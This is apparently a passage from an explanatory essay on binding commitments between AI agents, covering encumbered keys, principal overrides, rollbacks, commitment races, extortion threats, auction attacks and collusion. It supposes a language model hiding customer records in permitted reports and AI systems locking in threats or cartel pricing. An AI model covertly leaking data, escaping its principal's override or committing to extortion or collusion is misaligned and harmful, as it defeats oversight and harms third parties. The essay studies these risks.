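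Suppose A's good reputation is worth 18 in future cooperation, and defecting on B would gain it only 2. A rival of B offers A's owner 30 to defect on Friday. With an ordinary bribe, A could take the money and cooperate anyway. The owner could hand over the key instead, but the rival might then empty the account. With encumbrance, the rival can check in advance that the hardware will sign "defect" on Friday and give him no other use of the key, while B sees the same account as before.

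B may want to know that a program alone holds a key, or that a person holds it free of hidden conditions, and these need different evidence.

In the first case, the program generates the key inside protected hardware, and the attestation covers the code that did so. This assumes that the hardware is secure, that the code never releases the key, and that the owner could not predict the random numbers used to make it. The key also has to be new. Austgen and colleagues explain that once someone has disclosed a key, nobody can prove that the protected hardware alone holds it. TEE_HEE's developers could give up an existing X account because the program changed the password. But the secret key of an ordinary blockchain account cannot be changed, so the owner has to move the money to a new account that the program creates.

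Signatures made in advance are another reason to start with a new key. Before handing over an old key, its owner could sign a payment order and save it. B can reject old messages by requiring a fresh number in each one, but the owner could still send the saved order to the blockchain.

For the second case, *Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to rule out hidden conditions. According to *DAO Decentralization* (2023), a proof of complete knowledge establishes that an eavesdropper has seen, or could have seen, the whole secret key. A correctly built encumbered wallet can't produce this proof, because it could no longer enforce its conditions if the key leaked. Phones with protected hardware may soon make such proofs cheaply, if checking their signatures on a blockchain also becomes cheap. B would then have to trust the phone's hardware.

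A proof of complete knowledge shows that the key could have been copied, not that only one person has it. This is the opposite of what B wants when a program is supposed to have sole control. No key can meet both requirements, so an agent that wants to be bound needs an encumbered key whose conditions everyone can read, while a voter who wants to show that he has not sold his vote needs an unencumbered one.

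*DAO Decentralization* studies such vote buying in organisations whose members vote through smart contracts, and its authors published working code for it. They considered the immediate danger limited because secret vote buying matters mainly where power is widely spread, and a few large holders still dominated most of these organisations.

*Hiding a key without special hardware.* Program obfuscation would rewrite a program so that anyone could run it but nobody could extract the key inside. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* reports that a 2001 result ruled out the ideal form. Researchers have since shown that a weaker form is possible under reasonable assumptions, but with cautious settings, it is expected to take longer to run than the universe will last. Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, compares the field to practical zero-knowledge proofs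 around 2010, so large improvements may follow. Even fast obfuscation would not stop A's owner from copying the program and running it twice, so a rule such as "sign only one sale" would need an outside record of what the program had already signed.

### What the principal can still change

Changing a model's weights can commit an agent to taking a certain action, but Chan and colleagues object that the user can still shut the agent down. How serious this is depends on whether the agent has promised to do something or to refrain from it, and on what else the principal can do.

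| What the principal does | Promise to refrain | Promise to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Switches the program off** | Holds | Fails unless something else carries it out |
| **Cuts off its money or computing time** | Usually holds | Fails or comes late |
| **Installs a new program that keeps the key** | Fails if the new program allows the act | Fails if the new program leaves out the act |
| **Restores an earlier saved state** | Fails if the limit depends on the program's memory | May happen twice |

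Suppose A's program has the only key to an account holding 1,000 tokens and will not sell any before Friday. If the principal unplugs the machine on Wednesday, the tokens stay unsold, but if he can install another program with access to the same key, he can sell them all that day. So when A promises not to do something, B should worry more about whether the principal can replace the program than about whether he can shut it down.

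The last row applies to a program that may sell ten tokens a day and keeps its own count. After it has sold ten, the principal can restore a copy saved that morning, which has no record of the sales, and have it sell ten more. Chan and colleagues discuss such rollbacks as a useful way to undo an agent's mistakes, but a party that can roll back the program alone can also use this to break a commitment.

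Promises to act need something that survives the shutdown. A can sign a payment in advance and give it to B, who can submit it later even if A no longer exists. The money must be in an account that A cannot empty first, such as a smart contract. Several companies can also run copies of the program, so that one continues if another stops. Neither method can give B an hour on A's own machine after its owner has switched it off, so the most B can get is compensation.

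In program games, too, an owner can gain by switching a program off. Suppose A and B have both submitted the exact-copy program, and the rules count failure to sign as defection. A's owner waits until B's program has signed "cooperate", then cuts the power before A's program can sign. A gets 5 without changing any code. Running both programs on a neutral computer prevents this, and a deposit above 2 that A loses by not signing would deter it.

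### Why people may want an override

An override can be a useful safeguard. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that misunderstands its user and commits money to a project the user does not support. They also warn that better cooperation between agents can harm people outside the group, especially those less able to use the same technology. They propose oversight layers, which watch an agent for signs of trouble and let a person or another system step in. B may also want A to have an oversight layer, since a hijacked A could harm B as well as A's owner.

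Designers can make the override less damaging to the commitment. They can let the principal stop the program but not direct it, which is roughly the power TEE_HEE's developers had for a week. They can also attach a penalty to stopping it. If the principal forfeits 2.5 by stopping A, he has no reason to do so for a gain of 2, but he will still do so to prevent a mistake that would cause him a loss of 30.

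Requiring a week's notice before an update takes effect gives B time to withdraw its money. This works well for a continuing arrangement, but not if B has already done its part and is waiting for A.

Outsiders present a harder problem because they have no deposit to forfeit and never agreed to the rules. If two agents commit to something dangerous, a court or regulator needs a way to stop them without either side's consent. B must then accept some risk that the authority will act wrongly or that someone will steal the authority's access. That risk is minor in an exchange of computing time. An override that only the parties control is not good enough when a commitment could harm thousands of people.

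### Which failures more checking can fix

Verification has a *kernel*, the mechanism someone can inspect, and a *context*, the surrounding facts that make the result mean what people take it to mean. In the token example, the kernel includes the wrapper's rule and the attestation. The context includes the facts that no other copy of the key exists and that these are the tokens B cares about.

A mathematical check of The DAO's code might have caught the mistake in its kernel. TerraUSD, a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar, failed because of its context. Its code exchanged each unit for a dollar's worth of a companion currency, LUNA, but this supported TerraUSD's price only while people valued LUNA. When confidence collapsed in 2022, the two currencies lost about $45 billion in market value in under a week, although the code worked as designed.

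An unread model is a weakness in the kernel, and a short wrapper is a good way to fix it. The wrapper's rule may still fail to capture the promise, and there may be secret copies or earlier arrangements, but these are problems with the context. Control of the key and the power to update involve both the kernel and the context. B can inspect the code that creates a key or accepts an update, but needs other evidence of who can access the machine.

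B can sometimes move a fact from the context into the kernel. If the principal only promises a week's notice before any update, B has to trust him, but if the program enforces the notice, B can read the rule. A program can't enforce "and nobody else will do this", because it has no control over what happens elsewhere.

### A promise not to resell data

Suppose B has a list of 10,000 customers that would resell for $20,000. A wants to study the list and offers B $1,000, promising never to sell it. If B sends an ordinary file, A can prove that its agent's program contains no instruction for selling data, but the proof will give B almost no protection, because A's owner can copy the file and sell it himself.

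B therefore encrypts the list so that only an attested program on A's machine can read it. Inside the program, a language model analyzes the list, and a wrapper controls what information leaves.

**Can B predict what the program will release?** B cannot predict what the model will write, but it can limit how much gets out. Suppose each customer record takes 100 bits, and the wrapper releases only a monthly table of thirty 32-bit numbers. Even if the model hides customer records in those numbers, each report can carry only 960 bits, fewer than ten records. A year's reports could carry about 115 records, worth around $230. This limit means A gives up written explanations and any answer that doesn't fit in the table. The wrapper must also send every report at a fixed time, or the model could use the timing to leak more.

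**Can anyone else release the list?** A second copy of the model is harmless if it never receives the data, but a second copy of the whole program might release another twelve reports. The original program might also do this if A's owner restores it to an earlier state, so the count of reports has to be kept somewhere he cannot reset, such as a blockchain. Even then, B can't rule out that A bought the same names elsewhere.

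To detect a leak, B can add twenty invented customers that appear only in A's copy. If someone resells a randomly chosen tenth of the list, that tenth has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. But B knows the invented names too, and could leak them to frame A. If A forfeits a deposit over a leak, the money should therefore not go to B.

The decryption key needs even more care than a signing key, because someone with a copy can read the list without leaving a trace, whereas misusing a signing key usually leaves a signed message that others can find. B should insist that the program generate a new key, and should find out who has physical access to the machine. Splitting the key among several operators would again help only if they did not collude.

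Even with perfect control of the key, A could secretly sell another company the right to choose the questions. No customer record would leave the machine except through the permitted reports, but B might still lose a sale. If B objects, the agreement needs a separate term forbidding this, because the wrapper cannot detect whether A is asking a question for someone else.

If A's owner shuts the program down, the list is not released. If the only copy of the key is in memory that loses its contents without power, the shutdown also destroys B's data on that machine. But an updated program that inherited the key could print every record, so the old program must never pass the key to a new version. A promise to delete the list after thirty days requires the program to act, so it could fail if the machine is off on the thirtieth day and a saved copy of the key survives.

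A deposit could cover the remaining risk, but it would have to be large. If A could break into the hardware and sell the list for $20,000, and B had a 50% chance of proving it, the deposit would have to exceed $40,000, which is forty times what A is paying. For a deal of this size, B would probably do better to keep the list and run A's program on its own machine, releasing only the reports, though A would then have to trust B with its questions.

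## Threats, commitment races and collusion

A program that makes a promise believable can do the same for a threat. Suppose A has obtained a readable copy of B's customer list and demands $5,000 for not publishing it. B might refuse, because publishing the list would earn A nothing and would end A's chance of selling it. To make the threat credible, A can hand the list to a program that A cannot stop and that publishes the list on Friday unless B has paid. Hammond and colleagues warn that giving AI agents the means to bind themselves to cooperate may also let them make credible threats, which makes extortion easier.

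### A contract as a cut in the game tree

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) uses one model for both promises and threats. It represents a game as a tree in which each fork is one player's turn, each branch is a move, and the payoffs are at the tips. A player who deploys a smart contract permanently cuts off some of their own branches. They must leave at least one move at every fork, and must make the same cut at any forks they cannot tell apart. The rest of the contract's code is irrelevant, because the other players only need to know which moves remain.

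A leader can commit to ruining both players unless the follower accepts a loss. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) illustrates such a threat with a coin and a nuclear weapon. B, the follower, has a coin worth 1 and can keep it or give it to A, the leader. If B keeps it, A can do nothing or destroy them both. A would never choose destruction at that point, so B ignores the threat and keeps the coin. The table shows what happens if A can deploy a contract first.

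| A's contract | B's best reply | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts nothing | Keeps the coin | 0 | 1 |
| Cuts "destroy" | Keeps the coin | 0 | 1 |
| Cuts "do nothing" | Gives up the coin | 1 | 0 |

Choosing a contract is itself a move, so the model adds a first move to the game tree, in which A picks one of these rows. A picks the last row, the destruction never happens, and A loses nothing by making the threat as long as B understands it.

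Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a dominant firm that commits itself before its rival chooses. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that giving one player a contract is equivalent to making that player the Stackelberg leader. Having the first contract never leaves the leader worse off, since it can always deploy one that cuts none of its moves.

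If B has a contract too, A's contract can depend on which one B deploys. This is a reverse Stackelberg game. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate it with Britain's letters of last resort, in which a new prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. A letter ordering retaliation deters an enemy who knows its contents. But suppose the enemy has already ordered its submarines to attack if the letter orders retaliation. The prime minister must then either provoke an attack or leave the country without a deterrent.

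The same advantage exists in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose A commits first to a program that cooperates 40% of the time with any program that always cooperates, and defects against all others. B averages 1.2 if it always cooperates and gets at most 1 otherwise, so it always cooperates and A averages 4.2. Committing first lets A choose the equilibrium it likes best among the many that readable programs allow.

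Working out the best contract soon becomes impractical. A player with ten either-or decisions has up to 3^10, or 59,049, cuts, since at each fork they can keep both branches or drop either one. If a rival's earlier contract can respond to each cut in two ways, the rival has 2^59,049 contracts to choose from. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a faster algorithm for two contracts when everyone can see every move. It goes through the tree once and lists the outcomes the first player can force, and its running time grows only with the size of the tree multiplied by the number of tips.

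They suspect that no such shortcut exists for three contracts. When players cannot see all the moves, even one contract makes the problem NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a way to solve every case quickly. With no limit on the number of contracts, the problem is at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. These results concern the worst cases, and many real bargains will be simpler. But an agent in a market full of contracts may well issue a threat that backfires, or give in to one it should have refused.

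### An attack on an auction

In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) show how bidders could use such contracts against a seller. Suppose three bidders each want one of two identical slots, valuing a slot at $60, $80 and $100, and each knows the others' values. In an ordinary auction where winners pay their own bids, the top two bid just over $60 and win.

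The highest bidder now deploys a contract that bids two cents if the other two bidders commit to bidding one cent each, and just over $60 otherwise. If they comply, the highest bidder gets one slot and the other two draw lots for the second. The table omits the cents.

| | Ordinary auction | Everyone complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Bidder with value $60 gains** | $0 | $30 on average |
| **Bidder with value $80 gains** | $20 | $40 on average |
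| **Bidder with value $100 gains** | $40 | $100 |
| **Seller receives** | $120 | $0 |

Both of the others do better by complying, and the seller loses almost everything.

The bidder with the lowest value can also lead the attack, which may then leave another bidder worse off. Suppose three bidders value a slot at $25, $50 and $75. The $25 bidder commits to bidding just over $50 unless the others join the lottery. The $75 bidder would have gained $50 in an ordinary auction. Under this threat, it gains $25 if it refuses and $37.50 on average if it joins the lottery, so it joins.

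The attack fails if the values are too far apart. With values of $30, $80 and $100, the middle bidder gains $50 in the ordinary auction and only $40 from the lottery, so it refuses to join. In larger auctions, the leader can recruit a few such bidders by guaranteeing them a slot. Landis and Schwartzbach calculate that when many bidders have evenly spread values, the attack is almost always possible as long as bidders outnumber slots by less than 53%. The attack also works in second-price auctions and against the fee system that Ethereum has used since 2021 to allocate block space. Bidders who dislike risk are harder to recruit, because they must give up a certain gain for an uncertain one.

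### Which games are safe

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when the players can deploy contracts, in any order. They test two escrow programs that do the same job and find that only one is resilient.

The program that fails handles sales of digital files. The seller publishes a hash of the file, and both sides put down a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the program hashes the delivered file and compares the result with the published hash. Suppose the file is worth $200 to the buyer, the price is $120 and each deposit is $30. The seller deploys a second contract that will deliver the wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. If the buyer refuses, he gets his money back and gains nothing. If he complies, he gets the file and loses his deposit for making a false complaint, but he is still $50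 better off.

The seller gains nothing from this attack either, because the program does not pay him the lost deposit. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that an indifferent seller prefers to do harm, which is a weak motive. A program that paid him the deposit would give him a much stronger motive.

The second program sends disputes to an oracle that sometimes makes mistakes. A seller who forces a false complaint now risks losing the case, which makes the attack unprofitable. The fallible oracle therefore protects against this attack better than a perfect hash check does.

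A game that is resilient when several players can deploy contracts is also resilient when fewer can. If a game isn't resilient, giving one more player a contract may help, but only if that player commits early enough to threaten the player making the original threat, because a player who commits last cannot undo that threat.

### Racing to commit

Because the first player to commit has an advantage, each player has a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this could lead AI systems to bind themselves before they have thought it through.

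The danger is easiest to see in Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Chicken is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the two lowest payoffs swapped.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A drives on** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other has just done the same.

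Suppose each player must decide, before seeing the other's decision, whether to commit to driving on or to wait and talk. If both wait, they sign a contract to swerve and get 3 each. If B commits with probability q, A averages 5(1 − q) by committing and 3 − 2q by waiting, so committing is better whenever q is below two thirds. In the equilibrium where both players behave alike, each commits two thirds of the time. They crash in four cases out of nine and average only 1.67 each.

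*The Commitment Races problem* describes a race that depends on which commitments an agent has learned about when it makes its own choice, and not necessarily on timing. An agent that studies its rival first may discover a commitment that it then has to accommodate. It can therefore be better off committing in ignorance, even though both agents would gain if they learned more about each other first.

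Two agents can also clash when each only wants to protect itself from bullying. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that commit to punishing unfair demands and later find that they define fairness differently. Suppose systems A and B have 100 hours of computing time to divide, and B can use at most 50. One standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of their gains and gives each 50 hours. Another, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about 67 hours for A and 33 for B. If each has adopted the rule that favours it, their claims total 117 hours, and each is committed to punishing the other's claim.

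Kokotajlo answers the objection that a highly capable system would foresee this by arguing that the pressure is to commit early, when a system may not yet be so capable. He takes limited reassurance from how seldom people carry out devastating threats, because software can bind itself more easily and believably, and may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He also recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately couldn't bind herself to do it.

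Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big. The argument seems sound for agents that meet once, have a lot at stake and care only about consequences. It is weaker for agents that trade every day, because always giving in to threats attracts more of them, which gives an agent a reason to build a reputation for refusing.

### Commitments that leave room to adjust

In Chicken, a conditional commitment could prevent the crash: "I will drive on unless someone has committed to driving on before me." A blockchain puts all commitments in order, so the second player's condition applies and that player swerves. The faster player still gets 5 and the slower one 1. The players must also know in advance which commitments would clash, which is easy in Chicken but may be hard in a complicated negotiation.

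A ledger could also make every commitment provisional for an hour, so that players have time to notice a clash and whoever committed later can withdraw. But the waiting period works only if players cannot bind themselves outside the ledger, as a driver in a game of chicken does by throwing out the steering wheel.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that can renegotiate. Each program contains a default plan and a rule for replacing a bad outcome with one that every player prefers. The programs first compute the outcome of their default plans. If all their rules select the same improvement, they carry it out, and otherwise they follow their defaults. In the dispute over computing time, following the defaults might wreck the machine and leave nobody any hours. If both rules replace that outcome with "leave the machine intact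 and take 20 hours each", both agents gain, even though they still disagree about what is fair.

This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that makes them all better off whatever strategies they began with. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. He and Vincent Conitzer later developed it for principals who send delegates to bargain for them. The principals change their delegates' instructions so that a fight does less damage, but the delegates still bargain as if a fight would be as damaging as before.

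The race above shows how much that last condition matters. Suppose the principals replace the crash with a symbolic contest that leaves each of them with 1.5 instead of 0. If the delegates still treat a crash as worth 0, they commit as often as before, and the average payoff rises from 1.67 to 2.33. If they respond to the true figure, committing is always better than waiting, because it brings 1.5 instead of 1 against a rival who commits and 5 instead of 3 against one who waits. Both then always commit and get 1.5, which is less than the 1.67 they averaged before the change.

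The principals must therefore be able to prove that their delegates will behave as instructed. Leskelä, citing Oesterheld and Conitzer, notes that the commitment to the modified incentives must already be credible. The method reduces the damage from clashes only between agents that can already bind themselves.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, considers such improvements unusually robust because they need not shift bargaining power or settle what is fair. He also warns that AI systems, or the people supervising them, might first lock in commitments that rule these improvements out. His *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* describes how researchers could test language models for this tendency.

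### Whether a target can refuse to look

Leskelä thinks cooperation may be easier to commit to than extortion. Checking another agent's intentions often takes work from both sides. Someone who hopes to gain from a promise will gladly do that work, but the target of a threat can refuse. The law also makes extortion harder to commit to. A kidnapper, for example, cannot hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill his hostages.

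Refusing to look protects B only if A expects it. If A misjudges B and commits itself to the threat, B is harmed anyway. Suppose A gains 1 if the threat succeeds and loses 9 if it has to carry it out, and B always gives in to a threat it has read and never to one it hasn't. Threatening B is then worthwhile only if A is more than 90% sure that B will read the threat. If A would lose only 1 by carrying it out, a chance above 50% is enough. Refusing to look is therefore a good defence only against threats that would hurt A badly to carry out.

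Public contracts weaken this defence. Anyone can read a contract on a blockchain without its author's help, and B's software probably reads contracts routinely to check deposits and prices. A can therefore be fairly confident that B has seen the threat, even if B denies it. B could publish a wrapper program that ignores every contract B hasn't signed, but B would then also miss useful information, such as whether a supplier has already promised its stock to someone else.

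Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic mechanisms, which suit destructive threats well. This exception is large because short, readable programs are also the commitment devices that software agents can use most reliably today. Her claim is more convincing for agents whose intentions are hard to verify than for smart contracts.

*Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives ransomware as a familiar example of a program that commits to a threat. It encrypts the victim's files and demands payment for the key. The victim needs no proof of the threat, because the files are already locked and the attacker loses nothing by withholding the key. The attacker's difficulty is getting the victim to believe the promise that payment will bring the files back.

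But a smart contract can carry out a threat only by using what it controls, for example by destroying a deposit or placing a ruinous bid. For most physical threats, such as sinking a ship, A would still need a person or machine to act, and B would have to judge whether that person or machine would do it.

### Mistakes that nobody can stop

An automated threat may be carried out by mistake. Leskelä finds it inexplicable that the Soviet authorities told outsiders so little about Perimeter, their automatic system for nuclear retaliation. A secret system of this kind has all the risks of a false alarm but can't deter anyone who hasn't heard of it.

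Even a well-publicised machine is worthwhile only if it prevents more disasters than it causes. If false alarms would trigger it once in a thousand years on average, the chance of a mistaken launch over thirty years is about 3%. If a mistaken launch is as bad as an attack, the machine must lower the yearly chance of attack by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Hammond and colleagues point out that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that people cannot intervene, which is a reason to hand the decision to an AI system. This reason is weaker for very destructive threats. If an attacker would gain 10 and lose 1,000 in retaliation, a chance of retaliation just above 1% is enough to deter the attack. If an officer would refuse to launch half the time, the chance is still 50%, and the officer might also recognise a false alarm. Full automation therefore adds very little deterrence and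 removes the best protection against error.

Milder commitments can also go wrong. An agent that has bound itself to cooperate whatever happens can be exploited. Hammond and colleagues add that an agent could use a commitment to push risks onto others. For example, a company might lock up all its cash so that its partners have to pay its bills or lose a joint project.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

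Two firms that could fix prices also face a Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting the other. Each firm gets 3 if both cooperate, instead of the 1 it gets if both defect. Their customers usually lose more than the firms gain, because some people stop buying altogether. Courts generally refuse to enforce such agreements, so each firm worries that the other will cheat. A smart contract or a pair of readable programs can remove that worry, so the finding that transparency makes cooperation easier also applies to cartels.

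*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) shows how one seller could force its rivals to keep prices high. In its example, a row of popsicle stands represents the successive block producers who could process a customer's trade. Suppose a popsicle is worth $1 to the customer, and walking to the next stand reduces whatever he would gain there by a tenth. Without commitments, the first seller can charge only 10 cents, because the second would sell for nothing if necessary.

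The first seller now commits to giving its popsicles away if any other seller charges less than $1. The others cannot win the customer by undercutting, so they might as well charge $1. The first seller then charges the customer the full $1, and the customer's gain falls from 90 cents to nothing. The rivals gain nothing by complying, but a tiny bribe would give them a reason to. Landis and Schwartzbach do not think this attack is feasible today, partly because most blockchains offer contracts only a limited set of instructions.

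### What limits on commitment would cost

Limiting those instructions would be one safeguard. The attacks need contracts that can respond to other contracts, and even a check for one exact text can be enough. The exact-copy program uses the same kind of check to secure cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a blockchain that prevented contracts from reading one another would rule out both the attacks and this form of cooperation.

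Sellers can also choose rules that give attackers less to exploit. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that blockchains could use lotteries when users value a slot about equally. However, a lottery gives some slots to users who value them less. If three users value a slot at $60, $80 and $100 and two slots are available, the winners' values total $180 in an auction but average $160 in total in a lottery, which may also bring the seller nothing.

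Leskelä hopes that a system for verifying commitments could include basic rules against aggression, so that nobody could use it for extortion. The rules would have to distinguish extortion from ordinary enforcement, which also relies on threats. The exact-copy program relies on the threat of defecting against any other program, and a deposit contract relies on the threat of taking a player's 2.5. The deposit is easy to defend because both players signed the contract, so one possible rule is to enforce only penalties that the player paying them had accepted.

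That rule would stop A from extorting the coin, but it would not stop the bidders from cheating the seller, because all the bidders agree and the seller's signature is not required. Requiring consent from everyone affected would protect the seller, but it would also let an expensive supplier veto a deal between two cheaper ones.

A cap on the amount any contract can put at stake would limit the damage from threats and mistakes, but it would also limit the promises agents can make. With a cap of 10, two agents could still secure cooperation when defecting on a cooperator pays 5, but not when it pays 50, because the deposit would have to exceed 47.
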